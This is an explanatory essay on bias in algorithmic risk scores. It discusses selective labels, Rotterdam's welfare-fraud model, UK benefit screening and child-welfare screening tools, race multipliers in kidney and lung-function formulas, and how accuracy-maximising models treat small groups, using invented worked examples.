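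Uneven policing can even make a risk score look more accurate in one district than in another. Suppose a court flags 1,000 people in each district and half of each group commit a new crime. Police catch 100 of the 500 in the east and 200 of the 500 in the west, which has more police. The measured false discovery rate is then 90% in the east and 80% in the west, although the true rate is 50% in both. An auditor would conclude that flags are more trustworthy in the west.

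The size of the problem depends on the offence. A serious assault often leaves a victim and a hospital record, while drug use at home leaves neither. A score that predicts violent re-arrest therefore probably reflects what people actually did more closely than a score that predicts any re-arrest.

Court data also suffer from selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker treated in a certain way. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have offended if released. If judges release young defendants only when a relative promises to supervise them, the records show only how supervised young people behave. A model trained on those records will apply that pattern to young people without such a relative.

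### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Fraud investigators produce selective labels too. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year the city selected the highest-scoring recipients for investigation, 1,000 on average. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code. The city also released the training records by mistake, but without their labels.

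Those records covered only people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The label did not distinguish deceit from honest mistakes. About half of the people in the training data were labelled as fraud, whereas investigations of randomly chosen recipients found a breach in only about 21% of cases. Some of the records came from random checks, but others came from anonymous tips and from "theme" investigations of whole categories of people, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

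The mixture can make fraud rates differ between groups even when their rates are the same within each type of case. Suppose investigators find a breach in 60% of cases that start with a tip and 20% of those that start with a theme, for women and men alike. If tips account for 80% of investigations of women but only 20% of investigations of men, the fraud rate in the records is 52% for women and 28% for men. A model without a record of how each case began would treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. Lighthouse Reports describes this as a likely danger but does not know which groups it affected in Rotterdam.

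The file included only 52 recipients under 27. That age group made up nearly 7% of the welfare population, so a representative file would have included about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

The model had 315 inputs, including sex, neighbourhood, the number of days a person had been in financial difficulty, and caseworkers' comments on appearance. About 20 concerned language. To isolate the effect of an input, the journalists copied the training records, changed that input for everyone and compared the scores. Giving everyone poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth. Changing everyone's recorded sex from male to female made a person 1.25 times as likely to do so.

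Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the top tenth as in the data overall, but when the journalists changed only parenthood, the ratio fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from characteristics associated with parenthood, such as past relationships. People in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who were not. Combinations of characteristics had larger effects. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the top tenth as a profile of a single Dutch man.

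High scores for these groups do not prove that the model was wrong about them. Without the labels, Lighthouse Reports could not check whether women or people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often, and it had to run its tests on the unrepresentative training records, though a synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results. The model's weak performance is a stronger argument against it. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, this suggests that checks on people the model chose would find one in a little over 30%, so about two in three of those people would have done nothing wrong.

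Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had shown similar bias. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021, and it concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. But removing inputs does not change the labels. The city's random sample was a better source of labels because selection did not depend on tips, themes or earlier scores. Training on that sample alone would have meant fewer records, and investigators could still have judged some groups more harshly, but the under-27s would have appeared in roughly their true proportion. Amsterdam went further in trying to build a fairer welfare model with its Smart Check pilot, which it also abandoned.

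### Universal Credit in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. It has used machine learning to screen requests for advances, which are loans against a claimant's first payment. According to a 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, this is the only machine-learning model in live service at scale, and it is about three times as effective as a control group at identifying high-risk requests. The comparison is useful because a control group can provide outcomes for requests the model did not choose.

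DWP told a parliamentary committee that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model marked them as high-risk. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the screening discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. DWP has since published fairness assessments.

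The newer question is whether a model should also choose existing claims for checking. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. They may find an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to pick these cases, an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

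In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to identify Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

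Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff, rather than the model, makes any referral. The distinction matters less to the claimant, because a review can uncover what an investigator would look for. It also makes little difference to the labels, because each review still produces a finding. If later versions of the model learn only from claims that earlier versions picked, DWP will repeat Rotterdam's mistake. Reviewing a random set of claims as well as those the model picks would avoid this.

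### Past agency contact in child-welfare screening

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, and the tool gives a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under, investigation is the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to override it. Reports of abuse that meet the legal definition lead to an investigation whatever the score.

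The score predicts an official act, which *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes as a court-ordered removal from home within two years, if the county investigates. The first version also predicted re-referral, meaning another call about the same child. The county's human services department says in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped that target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A suspicious neighbour can produce a re-referral with one phone call, whereas removal requires an investigator and a judge to agree, so removal is probably a better indicator of real danger. Removal still depends on whom people report and how officials respond.

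The inputs include earlier referrals and the family's involvement with courts, jail and other county systems, but not race. Earlier contact may well predict danger, but it also reflects how closely officials have watched a family. Even a call that leads to no action adds to the family's file, which can raise the score on the next call.

Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population, yet about half of all referrals involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence for two explanations. Several studies found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse in Black children and more likely to miss it in White children. Other research finds a causal link between poverty and maltreatment, and finds that racial gaps shrink, and sometimes reverse, once researchers account for income. In the earlier equation, true rates and detection may both differ by race, and removal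 records cannot show how much each contributes to the gap.

The investigators who visit the home don't see the score, so it cannot directly sway the decision to remove a child. This is one protection against a feedback loop, but the score can still affect who gets investigated.

### Are the scores less biased than the people they assist?

Call screeners had their own biases before counties bought software, so a flawed score may still improve on their unaided decisions. The evidence for this argument is strongest in child welfare.

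In its first years, Allegheny's tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, according to Carnegie Mellon research reported by AP. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced the racial gap in actual investigations. Before its introduction, the share of referrals that screeners sent to investigation was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points, and by 6.0 points among the highest-risk referrals. Both findings can be true because screeners had previously sent Black families to investigation more often than White families with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated retrospectively. A score that flags Black children more often can therefore still narrow the gap if screeners follow it.

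Investigating fewer endangered Black children would also narrow the gap, so the researchers checked for missed cases. They counted a referral as missed if screeners turned it away and a child involved in it entered foster care within six months. The rate of missed cases fell from 3.02% to 2.70% for referrals involving Black children and from 1.50% to 1.17% for those involving White children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups.

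These checks treat agency decisions as the truth. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that courts may remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that happens. Their argument is a fair defence of comparisons over time, but it does not justify reading the remaining difference between Black and White families as a difference in danger to children. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. In the yearly figures for all referrals, the gap fell sharply at first and then partly returned, while among high-risk referrals the reduction lasted.

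Researchers elsewhere have also not found that scores widen racial gaps. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed maltreatment fell by around 1% after agencies adopted scores, mainly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

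A risk score can correct a caseworker's judgment only if the caseworker pays attention to it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed team meetings covering 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Randomly chosen teams saw a score from 1 to 20 after their initial discussion. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions overall, and only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and called middling ones "useless".

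When the score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers usually explained it away, often by attributing it to the family's past contact with the agency. One team turned away a referral with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. That is a reasonable objection to a score based on old records, but caseworkers who discount any score they dislike will also discount scores that would have corrected a prejudice. The recordings date from the tool's early months in one county, where no score triggered an investigation by default. In Allegheny, much of the narrowing came from referrals that scored above the cutoff for investigation by default.

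The most convincing test would assign scores at random and judge the results by an outcome that the agency does not produce. The experiment in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) comes close. It gave some child-protection workers access to a score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that this reduced hospital stays for child injuries and racial disparities in agency contact. Hospital stays are a suitable outcome because a child with a broken arm goes to hospital whether or not a caseworker has opened a file. But only 4% of the children in contact with the agency were Black, so the result may not apply to a county like Allegheny.

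Nobody has comparable evidence for Rotterdam's model. The city could have produced some by asking caseworkers which people in its random sample they would have investigated, scoring the same people with the model, and counting how many law-abiding recipients in each group the caseworkers would have picked and how many the model would have picked.

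## Race and its correlates as inputs

Race can affect a score directly, as an input, or indirectly, through other inputs that vary with it. Developers sometimes include race in the formula, and for decades American doctors used such formulas to assess kidney and lung function. In other cases developers leave race out, but the model recovers part of its effect from inputs such as postcode. Removing race from a formula ends its direct effect but can increase its indirect effect.

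### How a postcode takes over the effect of race

In the invented city, 10% of households in the north and 20% in the south enter a shelter. Suppose the district itself makes no difference. Landlords everywhere turn away Black tenants, so 25% of Black households and 5% of White households enter a shelter, wherever they live. The two districts are equal in size, and Black households make up 75% of the south and 25% of the north. A regression with both inputs has the form

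y = a + b·x + c·r

where y is the predicted rate of shelter entry, x is 1 for a household in the south and 0 for one in the north, and r is 1 for a Black household and 0 for a White one. The best fit has a = 5, b = 0 and c = 20 percentage points, so the model gives the district no weight.

If the analysts delete r and fit the model again, the coefficient on the district changes from b to

b + c·d

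where d is the difference between the Black share of the south and that of the north, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The new coefficient is 0 + 20 × 0.5 = 10 points. The model now treats a southern address as a sign of risk, although a household that moved south would be in no more danger than before. The coefficient would stay the same only if race had no effect (c = 0) or the two districts had the same racial mix (d = 0).

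| Household | True risk, and score with race | Score without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black, south | 25% | 20% |
| Black, north | 25% | 10% |
| White, south | 5% | 20% |
| White, north | 5% | 10% |

Without race as an input, the average score is 17.5% for Black households and 12.5% for White ones. Removing race narrows the gap from 20 points to 5, but the largest errors affect people who live where their group is in the minority. In the rent programme, Black households in the north would lose help they need. If the model also had surnames, schools and languages as inputs, it could predict race almost exactly, so removing race would change very little. The health-spending algorithm also had no race input.

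The analysts could stop the district from standing in for race by fitting the model with r included and then entering the same value of r for everyone. The district would keep its coefficient of zero, but every household would then get the same score, and the city could not find the families at greatest risk.

Some researchers have proposed stricter rules that would remove both the direct and indirect effects of race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object that these rules require someone to say what would have happened if a person's race had been different, which may be impossible to define precisely. They add that under one prominent version, the only permissible algorithm in many situations makes the same decision for everybody, much like the city's model with r held constant.

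### A multiplier for kidney function

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, from the blood. Measuring the rate at which they filter blood is slow and expensive, so doctors normally estimate it from the creatinine level in a blood sample. The result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is above 90 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) in a healthy adult under 60 and below 15 in the most severe stage of kidney disease. A high creatinine level can mean that the kidneys filter slowly or that the body makes a lot of creatinine. The usual formulas do not measure how much the body makes, so they use age and sex as stand-ins, and from 1999 they also used race.

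Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace the multiplier to a trial of low-protein diets. The trial's researchers built an equation from the records of 1,628 patients. Study staff had assigned ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian patients as White. Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than White patients of the same age, sex and measured filtration rate. To justify using race, the researchers cited earlier reports that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues consider those reports badly flawed. A simplified version of the equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21.

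The 2009 CKD-EPI equation replaced this figure with 1.159. In its data, Black participants' measured filtration rate was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval was narrow, from 1.144 to 1.170, but a precise average for one set of participants need not apply elsewhere. Mohottige and colleagues report that the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and that the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent in Europe. A multiplier that captured something common to people of African ancestry should have worked in these populations too.

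In the United States, the multiplier affected access to transplants. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who is offered a kidney, and an adult on the list starts to accrue it only when their eGFR is 20 or less or when they begin dialysis (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*). Suppose a White patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same blood result, and the formula gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The White patient qualifies, but the Black patient's value becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is over the limit.

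The Black patient qualifies only when the unadjusted value falls to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If it falls by 2 units a year, the multiplier delays qualification by about 16 months. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when the formula left out race.

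It is harder to say which formula is more accurate. The table shows the median errors of three versions of the 2009 equation in 4,050 people whose filtration rate researchers had measured directly.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| With the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Multiplier deleted, nothing else changed | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

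The third version, which American guidelines adopted in 2021, spreads the error across both groups, as the shelter model did after race was removed as an input. For Black patients, the typical error is about as large as it was with the multiplier, but in the opposite direction. The choice between these two versions therefore depends on which error does more harm. Overestimating kidney function delays a transplant. Underestimating it brings a referral forward, but can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the kidneys clear, or to diagnose disease in someone who doesn't have it. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that simply deleting the multiplier would classify another 981,038 Black adults as having chronic kidney disease.

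A better measurement largely avoids this choice. Cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine does. Formulas that combine the two without race are more accurate than those that use creatinine alone, and their errors differ less between groups. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of adults in England with moderate kidney disease, found no evidence that the accuracy of any formula containing cystatin C differed by ethnic group. The 2021 creatinine formula was less accurate for Black participants than for White ones.

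### Giving waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, banned race-based eGFR formulas on 27 July 2022. The ban applied only to new calculations, so people already on the list kept their start dates from the old formulas. A second policy, in force since 5 January 2023, gave hospitals a year to search their lists for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race multiplier and to request a correction. In OPTN's example, a candidate has an old result of 22 with the multiplier and 19 without it, so their waiting time now starts on the date of that test, even if they joined the list later.

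Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the correction in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using records of 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates received corrections by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years and the largest was 21.2. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), while the rate for all other candidates did not change significantly.

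One group could gain without another losing, even though kidneys are scarce, because the supply was growing. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) reports 49,296 kidney transplants in the two years before the 2022 ban and 54,621 in the two years after it. The correction may still have disadvantaged other candidates, who might have gained more without it.

In Li's figures, the chance that a Black candidate would receive a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. It rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although the multiplier had never applied to them, so some of the improvement for Black candidates would probably have happened without the correction. The evidence from *JAMA Internal Medicine* is stronger because it shows a sudden change when the correction began, and only among Black candidates.

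After the initial rise, transplant rates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. At that pace it would take more than four years to cancel the rise. The decline was the same for all other candidates, so Black candidates seem to have kept their relative gain at least until June 2025, when the data end. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, interviewed in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, attributes the plateau to the fact that the policy corrected a past wrong but did not make it easier to get onto the list. Patients who join the list now can still claim a correction, but fewer of them will have old race-based results over time.

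Khazanchi told AP, in a report carried by Newsday, that he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a correction. Some people could not qualify because they first learned of their kidney disease when their kidneys failed. Others may have had the right test result, but in records their transplant centre could not find.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) examined 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, whom the national system had identified as possible candidates for a correction. Only 109 received one. Another 104 had no qualifying laboratory result in the hospital's records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026)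 describes a study of the policy by Jesse Schold, who points out that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old results. The correction for one racial disadvantage therefore depended on records that people with little medical care were less likely to have.

*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposes requiring hospitals to write down which sources they will search and to tell every candidate whether they found evidence. This would make searches more consistent, but it cannot supply results for tests that were never done.

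OPTN has also removed race from its score for the quality of donated kidneys. The old score rated kidneys from Black donors as up to 20% more likely to fail (OPTN, 2025). A version without donor race took effect on 31 October 2024.

### Lung function and the meaning of normal

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. Doctors divide the result by the value expected in a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected value often also depended on race, and was lower for Black people. Suppose a Black veteran blows out 2.6 litres in one second. If the race-based formula predicts 3.4 litres, the result is 76% of the expected value. If a race-neutral formula predicts 3.8 litres, it is 68%. Under the rules of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a result of 76% gives a disability rating of 10%, while 68% gives a rating of 30%, which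 pays more.

The lower expected values came from measurements of people whom researchers considered healthy. If pollution, poor housing or dangerous work had damaged some of these people's lungs without causing obvious illness, the formula would treat that damage as normal for their race. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 1974 study that found lower average lung function in healthy Black workers. The researchers acknowledged that social and economic factors might have contributed, but suggested that these might be unimportant because the difference was so consistent. Social disadvantage can also be consistent, so this is weak evidence that those factors were unimportant.

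Employers could benefit from the adjustment. The asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of a class action by arguing that they did not meet the race-specific standard for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

In 2022 an international group of lung specialists published race-neutral equations that are in effect a weighted average across racial groups. In five datasets covering 369,077 people, the old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital care and death about equally well. Their C statistics differed by at most about 0.01. The C statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome also had worse lung function than a randomly chosen person who did not.

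The new equations, however, would change the findings on impaired breathing for an estimated 12.5 million people in the American population. Findings of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. A formula can move millions of people across a cutoff and still rank them in nearly the same order. Its accuracy can therefore stay nearly identical as measured by the C statistic, which averages over every possible cutoff, even though a disability rating depends on a few fixed ones.

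The change would not help Black people in every setting, because a lower lung-function score helps someone seeking compensation but hurts someone seeking a job or an operation. About 754,000 Black adults could fall below the lung-function standard for firefighters, although many would never apply. One experiment found that surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer, which could spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

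Clinics are dropping race-based equations faster than compensation systems are. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in 2023, and Khazanchi and colleagues report that health systems have begun to adopt them. Most US states, however, rely on the American Medical Association's guides to rating impairment, and some require old editions by law. The guides' editorial panel agreed in July 2024 to drop race-based equations, but a year later the change had not appeared in print. Federal rules on occupational safety and veterans' benefits also still required race-based equations in certain programmes at that time. The shift in payments between Black and White veterans is therefore a projected effect of reform.

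Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors and agencies to encourage people with low ratings to seek new ones, on the model of the kidney correction. For workers whose payments would fall, they suggest a period in which both kinds of equation remain acceptable. They also argue that neither equation solves the more basic problem that lung volume at rest is a poor guide to whether someone can do a particular job.

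### When race improves a patient's own estimate

Diabetes screening provides a better argument for keeping race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared models that estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. The threshold for a blood test was a risk of 1.5%. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimates a risk of 1.15%. About 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes, so this patient should be offered a test but would not be. The same model estimates a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5, but the true figure is about 1.3%, so this patient would be tested unnecessarily. Overall, the model without race would fail to screen nearly 14% of all Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients unnecessarily.

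These errors are mostly small. The city's threshold rule assigns a loss of 1 − c to a miss and c to a false alarm, so the expected gain from testing someone with risk p is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c. For the Asian patient, that is 2% − 1.5%, or half a percentage point. For someone with a 10% risk, it is 8.5 points, 17 times as much. The patients whom the model without race misses tend to be close to the threshold, so each loses little. Their number still matters, because the loss falls mainly on groups that already have more undiagnosed disease.

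Opponents of race as an input argue that the category is too crude for medicine. "Asian" covers people with very different ancestries and diets, and a slight Black patient got the same kidney-function multiplier as a muscular one. Mohottige and colleagues add that race is a social classification whose meaning changes between countries, and that treating it as a biological trait has long harmed Black patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that guarding against biological determinism may be a good reason to leave race out, but they want people who do so to acknowledge the harm to patients. Including race can also make the score reproduce bias in the label, as it did in the model trained on diagnosed diabetes.

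Much of this disagreement depends on what the race term does in each formula. In diabetes screening, it adjusts the forecast of a disease that a blood test can then confirm or rule out, so a mistaken forecast leads at most to an unnecessary test or a missed one. In the kidney formula, it stood in for unmeasured differences in creatinine production, and the adjusted number directly determined when a patient's waiting time began. In spirometry, it changed the definition of healthy lungs, so a group with worse lungs had to be sicker to count as impaired. The argument for including race is good for diabetes screening, provided that the label comes from testing everyone. It is weak for the kidney formula now that laboratories can measure cystatin C, and weaker still for spirometry, where the adjustment can hide the harm that a disability payment is meant to compensate.

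### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the prohibition to the tools, automated or not, that hospitals, clinics and other covered organisations use to support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The regulation does not ban race as an input, whereas US credit law forbids lenders to consider it. A hospital could keep a race-aware diabetes score, but Khazanchi and colleagues warn that a hospital still using race-based lung equations may be breaking the rule.

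The regulation has survived one court case. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider Section 1557 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists those parts, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce them.

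The duty to search for risky tools covers only tools whose inputs directly measure a protected characteristic. Tools that use postcodes or past spending instead are still subject to the general ban on discrimination, but hospitals have no specific duty to look for them.

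## Average loss and the weight given to small groups

A model can serve a small group badly even if every label in its training records is correct. Training minimises the average loss over all the records, and if the rule that suits most people does not suit a small group, the lowest average may come from ignoring that group.

### One cutoff for two groups

Suppose the invented city now has enough money to help every household it flags. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 rent flats and 100 live in mobile-home parks, where they own the home but rent the land under it. Each household has a risk score from 0 to 100. Flat renters who score above 50 later enter a shelter, and those who score below 50 do not. The dividing line for mobile-home residents is 40, because a family that loses its plot usually loses its home too. Each point between 40 and 50 contains 1% of each group, so within that range, moving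 the cutoff for flagging households one point further from a group's dividing line adds one percentage point to that group's error rate.

The city has to use a single cutoff, c, for everyone. For any c between 40 and 50, the average error in per cent is

0.9 × (50 − c) + 0.1 × (c − 40) = 41 − 0.8c

which is lowest when c = 50.

| Cutoff | Error, flat renters | Error, mobile-home residents | Average error |
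|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 45 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 9% |

With a cutoff of 50, the model classifies 99% of households correctly, and all of its errors are in the small group. Ten mobile-home families will enter a shelter without having been offered help.

A cutoff of 45 gives both groups the same error rate but raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 50. The city still misses 5 mobile-home families, and it now pays 45 flat renters who would have managed without aid. That is nine unneeded grants for each extra family it reaches, so this cutoff is better only if missing a family is more than nine times as bad as wasting a grant.

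This happens even when the groups are nearly equal in size. If flat renters made up 51% of applicants, the average loss would still be lowest at their ideal cutoff, because moving toward the other group's ideal would harm slightly more people than it helped. With a 90–10 split, if the loss were instead the square of the distance from each group's ideal cutoff, the best compromise would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the minority has some influence, but the cutoff is still nine points from its ideal and only one point from the majority's.

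The groups' interests conflict only because the model has to use one cutoff for both. If it had an input for type of housing, it could learn to use 50 for flats and 40 for mobile homes, and nobody would be misjudged. This is not always possible, because lenders are not allowed to use race as an input, and a group may have too few records for a model to learn its pattern reliably.

### Accuracy as a social welfare function

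Rosenfeld and Xu show that maximising accuracy is equivalent to maximising a particular social welfare function. In this function, W = Σ wᵢuᵢ, uᵢ is 1 if the model predicts person i correctly and 0 otherwise, and every weight wᵢ is 1. W is then the number of correct predictions, which in the city's case is 990 with a cutoff of 50 and 950 with a cutoff of 45.

On this reading, correct predictions are a scarce resource, and choosing a model means choosing who gets them. With a cutoff of 50, the model is correct for all 900 flat renters and 90 of the 100 mobile-home residents. A more flexible model, such as one with two cutoffs, makes more correct predictions.

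The formula assumes that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone. Rosenfeld and Xu relax this by multiplying each person's term by v, the value of a correct prediction to that person. If a correct prediction is worth ten times as much to a mobile-home family as to a flat renter, the best cutoff moves from 50 to 40. No pair of fixed weights makes 45 the single best cutoff, because the weighted total changes at a constant rate between 40 and 50. An objective based only on results for the worse-served group would give a cutoff of 45. Rosenfeld and Xu also point out that people who know the system favours those with more at stake have a reason to exaggerate how much a correct prediction is worth to them.

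The assumption that people benefit from being predicted correctly is less plausible. A correct diagnosis usually helps a patient, but a borrower whom a bank correctly expects to default is refused a loan, and a renter whom the city wrongly flags receives a grant.

Rosenfeld and Xu doubt that better data and methods will eventually make accurate predictions plentiful, because they regard scarcity as inherent in any social system, but they accept that they may be wrong. The example supports both sides. More records of the same kind would leave the single best cutoff at 50, while one new input would remove the conflict. However, if the city had only 200 grants to give, the grants would remain scarce no matter how good its predictions were.

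### Working back from decisions to weights

Economists sometimes start with an existing policy, such as a tax schedule, and ask how much weight each person's welfare would need for that policy to be the best one. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) applies this method to machine learning. In its model, a planner divides a fixed budget of some good to maximise Σ wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is the weight it receives. Everyone has the same utility function, and each extra unit of the good raises a person's utility, but by no more than the previous unit did.

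Their first proposition is that, for any set of decisions that minimises a loss, there are welfare weights under which the planner would make the same decisions. The second gives the form of those weights:

wᵢ = k / mᵢ

Here mᵢ is person i's marginal gain, the extra utility from a little more of the good, and k is a constant set by the budget. If another dollar for Ana added more to the weighted total than another dollar for Ben, the planner would move a dollar from Ben to Ana. At the best allocation no such move helps, so w × m must be the same for both. Whoever gains less from an extra dollar must therefore have the larger weight.

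Suppose a lender's model divides 10,000 dollars of credit between Ana and Ben. Ana has 34,000 dollars and gets 6,000 more, while Ben has 16,000 and gets 4,000, so they end up with 40,000 and 20,000 to spend. If utility is the logarithm of money, the marginal utility of a dollar is 1 divided by the amount a person has, so an extra dollar does Ben twice as much good. A planner would choose this split only if Ana's welfare counted twice as much as Ben's, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

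We can conclude that the lender values Ana twice as much as Ben only if we assume a particular utility function. If every dollar is equally useful to everyone, the same split implies equal weights. If the benefit of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's money, it implies weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. The lender's loan and repayment records do not show which assumption is right.

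The weights also do not show that the split is good, because almost any split has such weights. Hu and Chen's proof takes the decisions as given and does not rely on their minimising a loss. If the lender had instead drawn lots and given Ana 9,000 dollars and Ben 1,000, logarithmic utility would imply a weight for Ana about 2.5 times Ben's, and a planner with those weights would approve of that split.

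Yes-or-no decisions reveal even less about the weights. In the rent programme, the last place would have raised one household's welfare by 6 units and another's by 4. If the model gives the place to the household that gains 4, that household's weight must be at least 1.5 times the other's, but it could be 2 or 200 times. Setting the weights exactly to k / m does not narrow this down, because every household's weighted gain is then the same and the planner has no reason to prefer one way of filling the places over another.

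An earlier paper, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018), breaks these ties by multiplying k / m by a function of the model's score. Any function that rises with the score works, so the decisions still do not determine the size of the weights.

The method is more useful when someone states the utility function openly. A lender that accepts logarithmic utility but cannot explain why Ana should count double has a reason to reconsider the split. Hu and Chen use the framework mainly to examine how fairness constraints affect people's welfare.

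### When poorly served users leave

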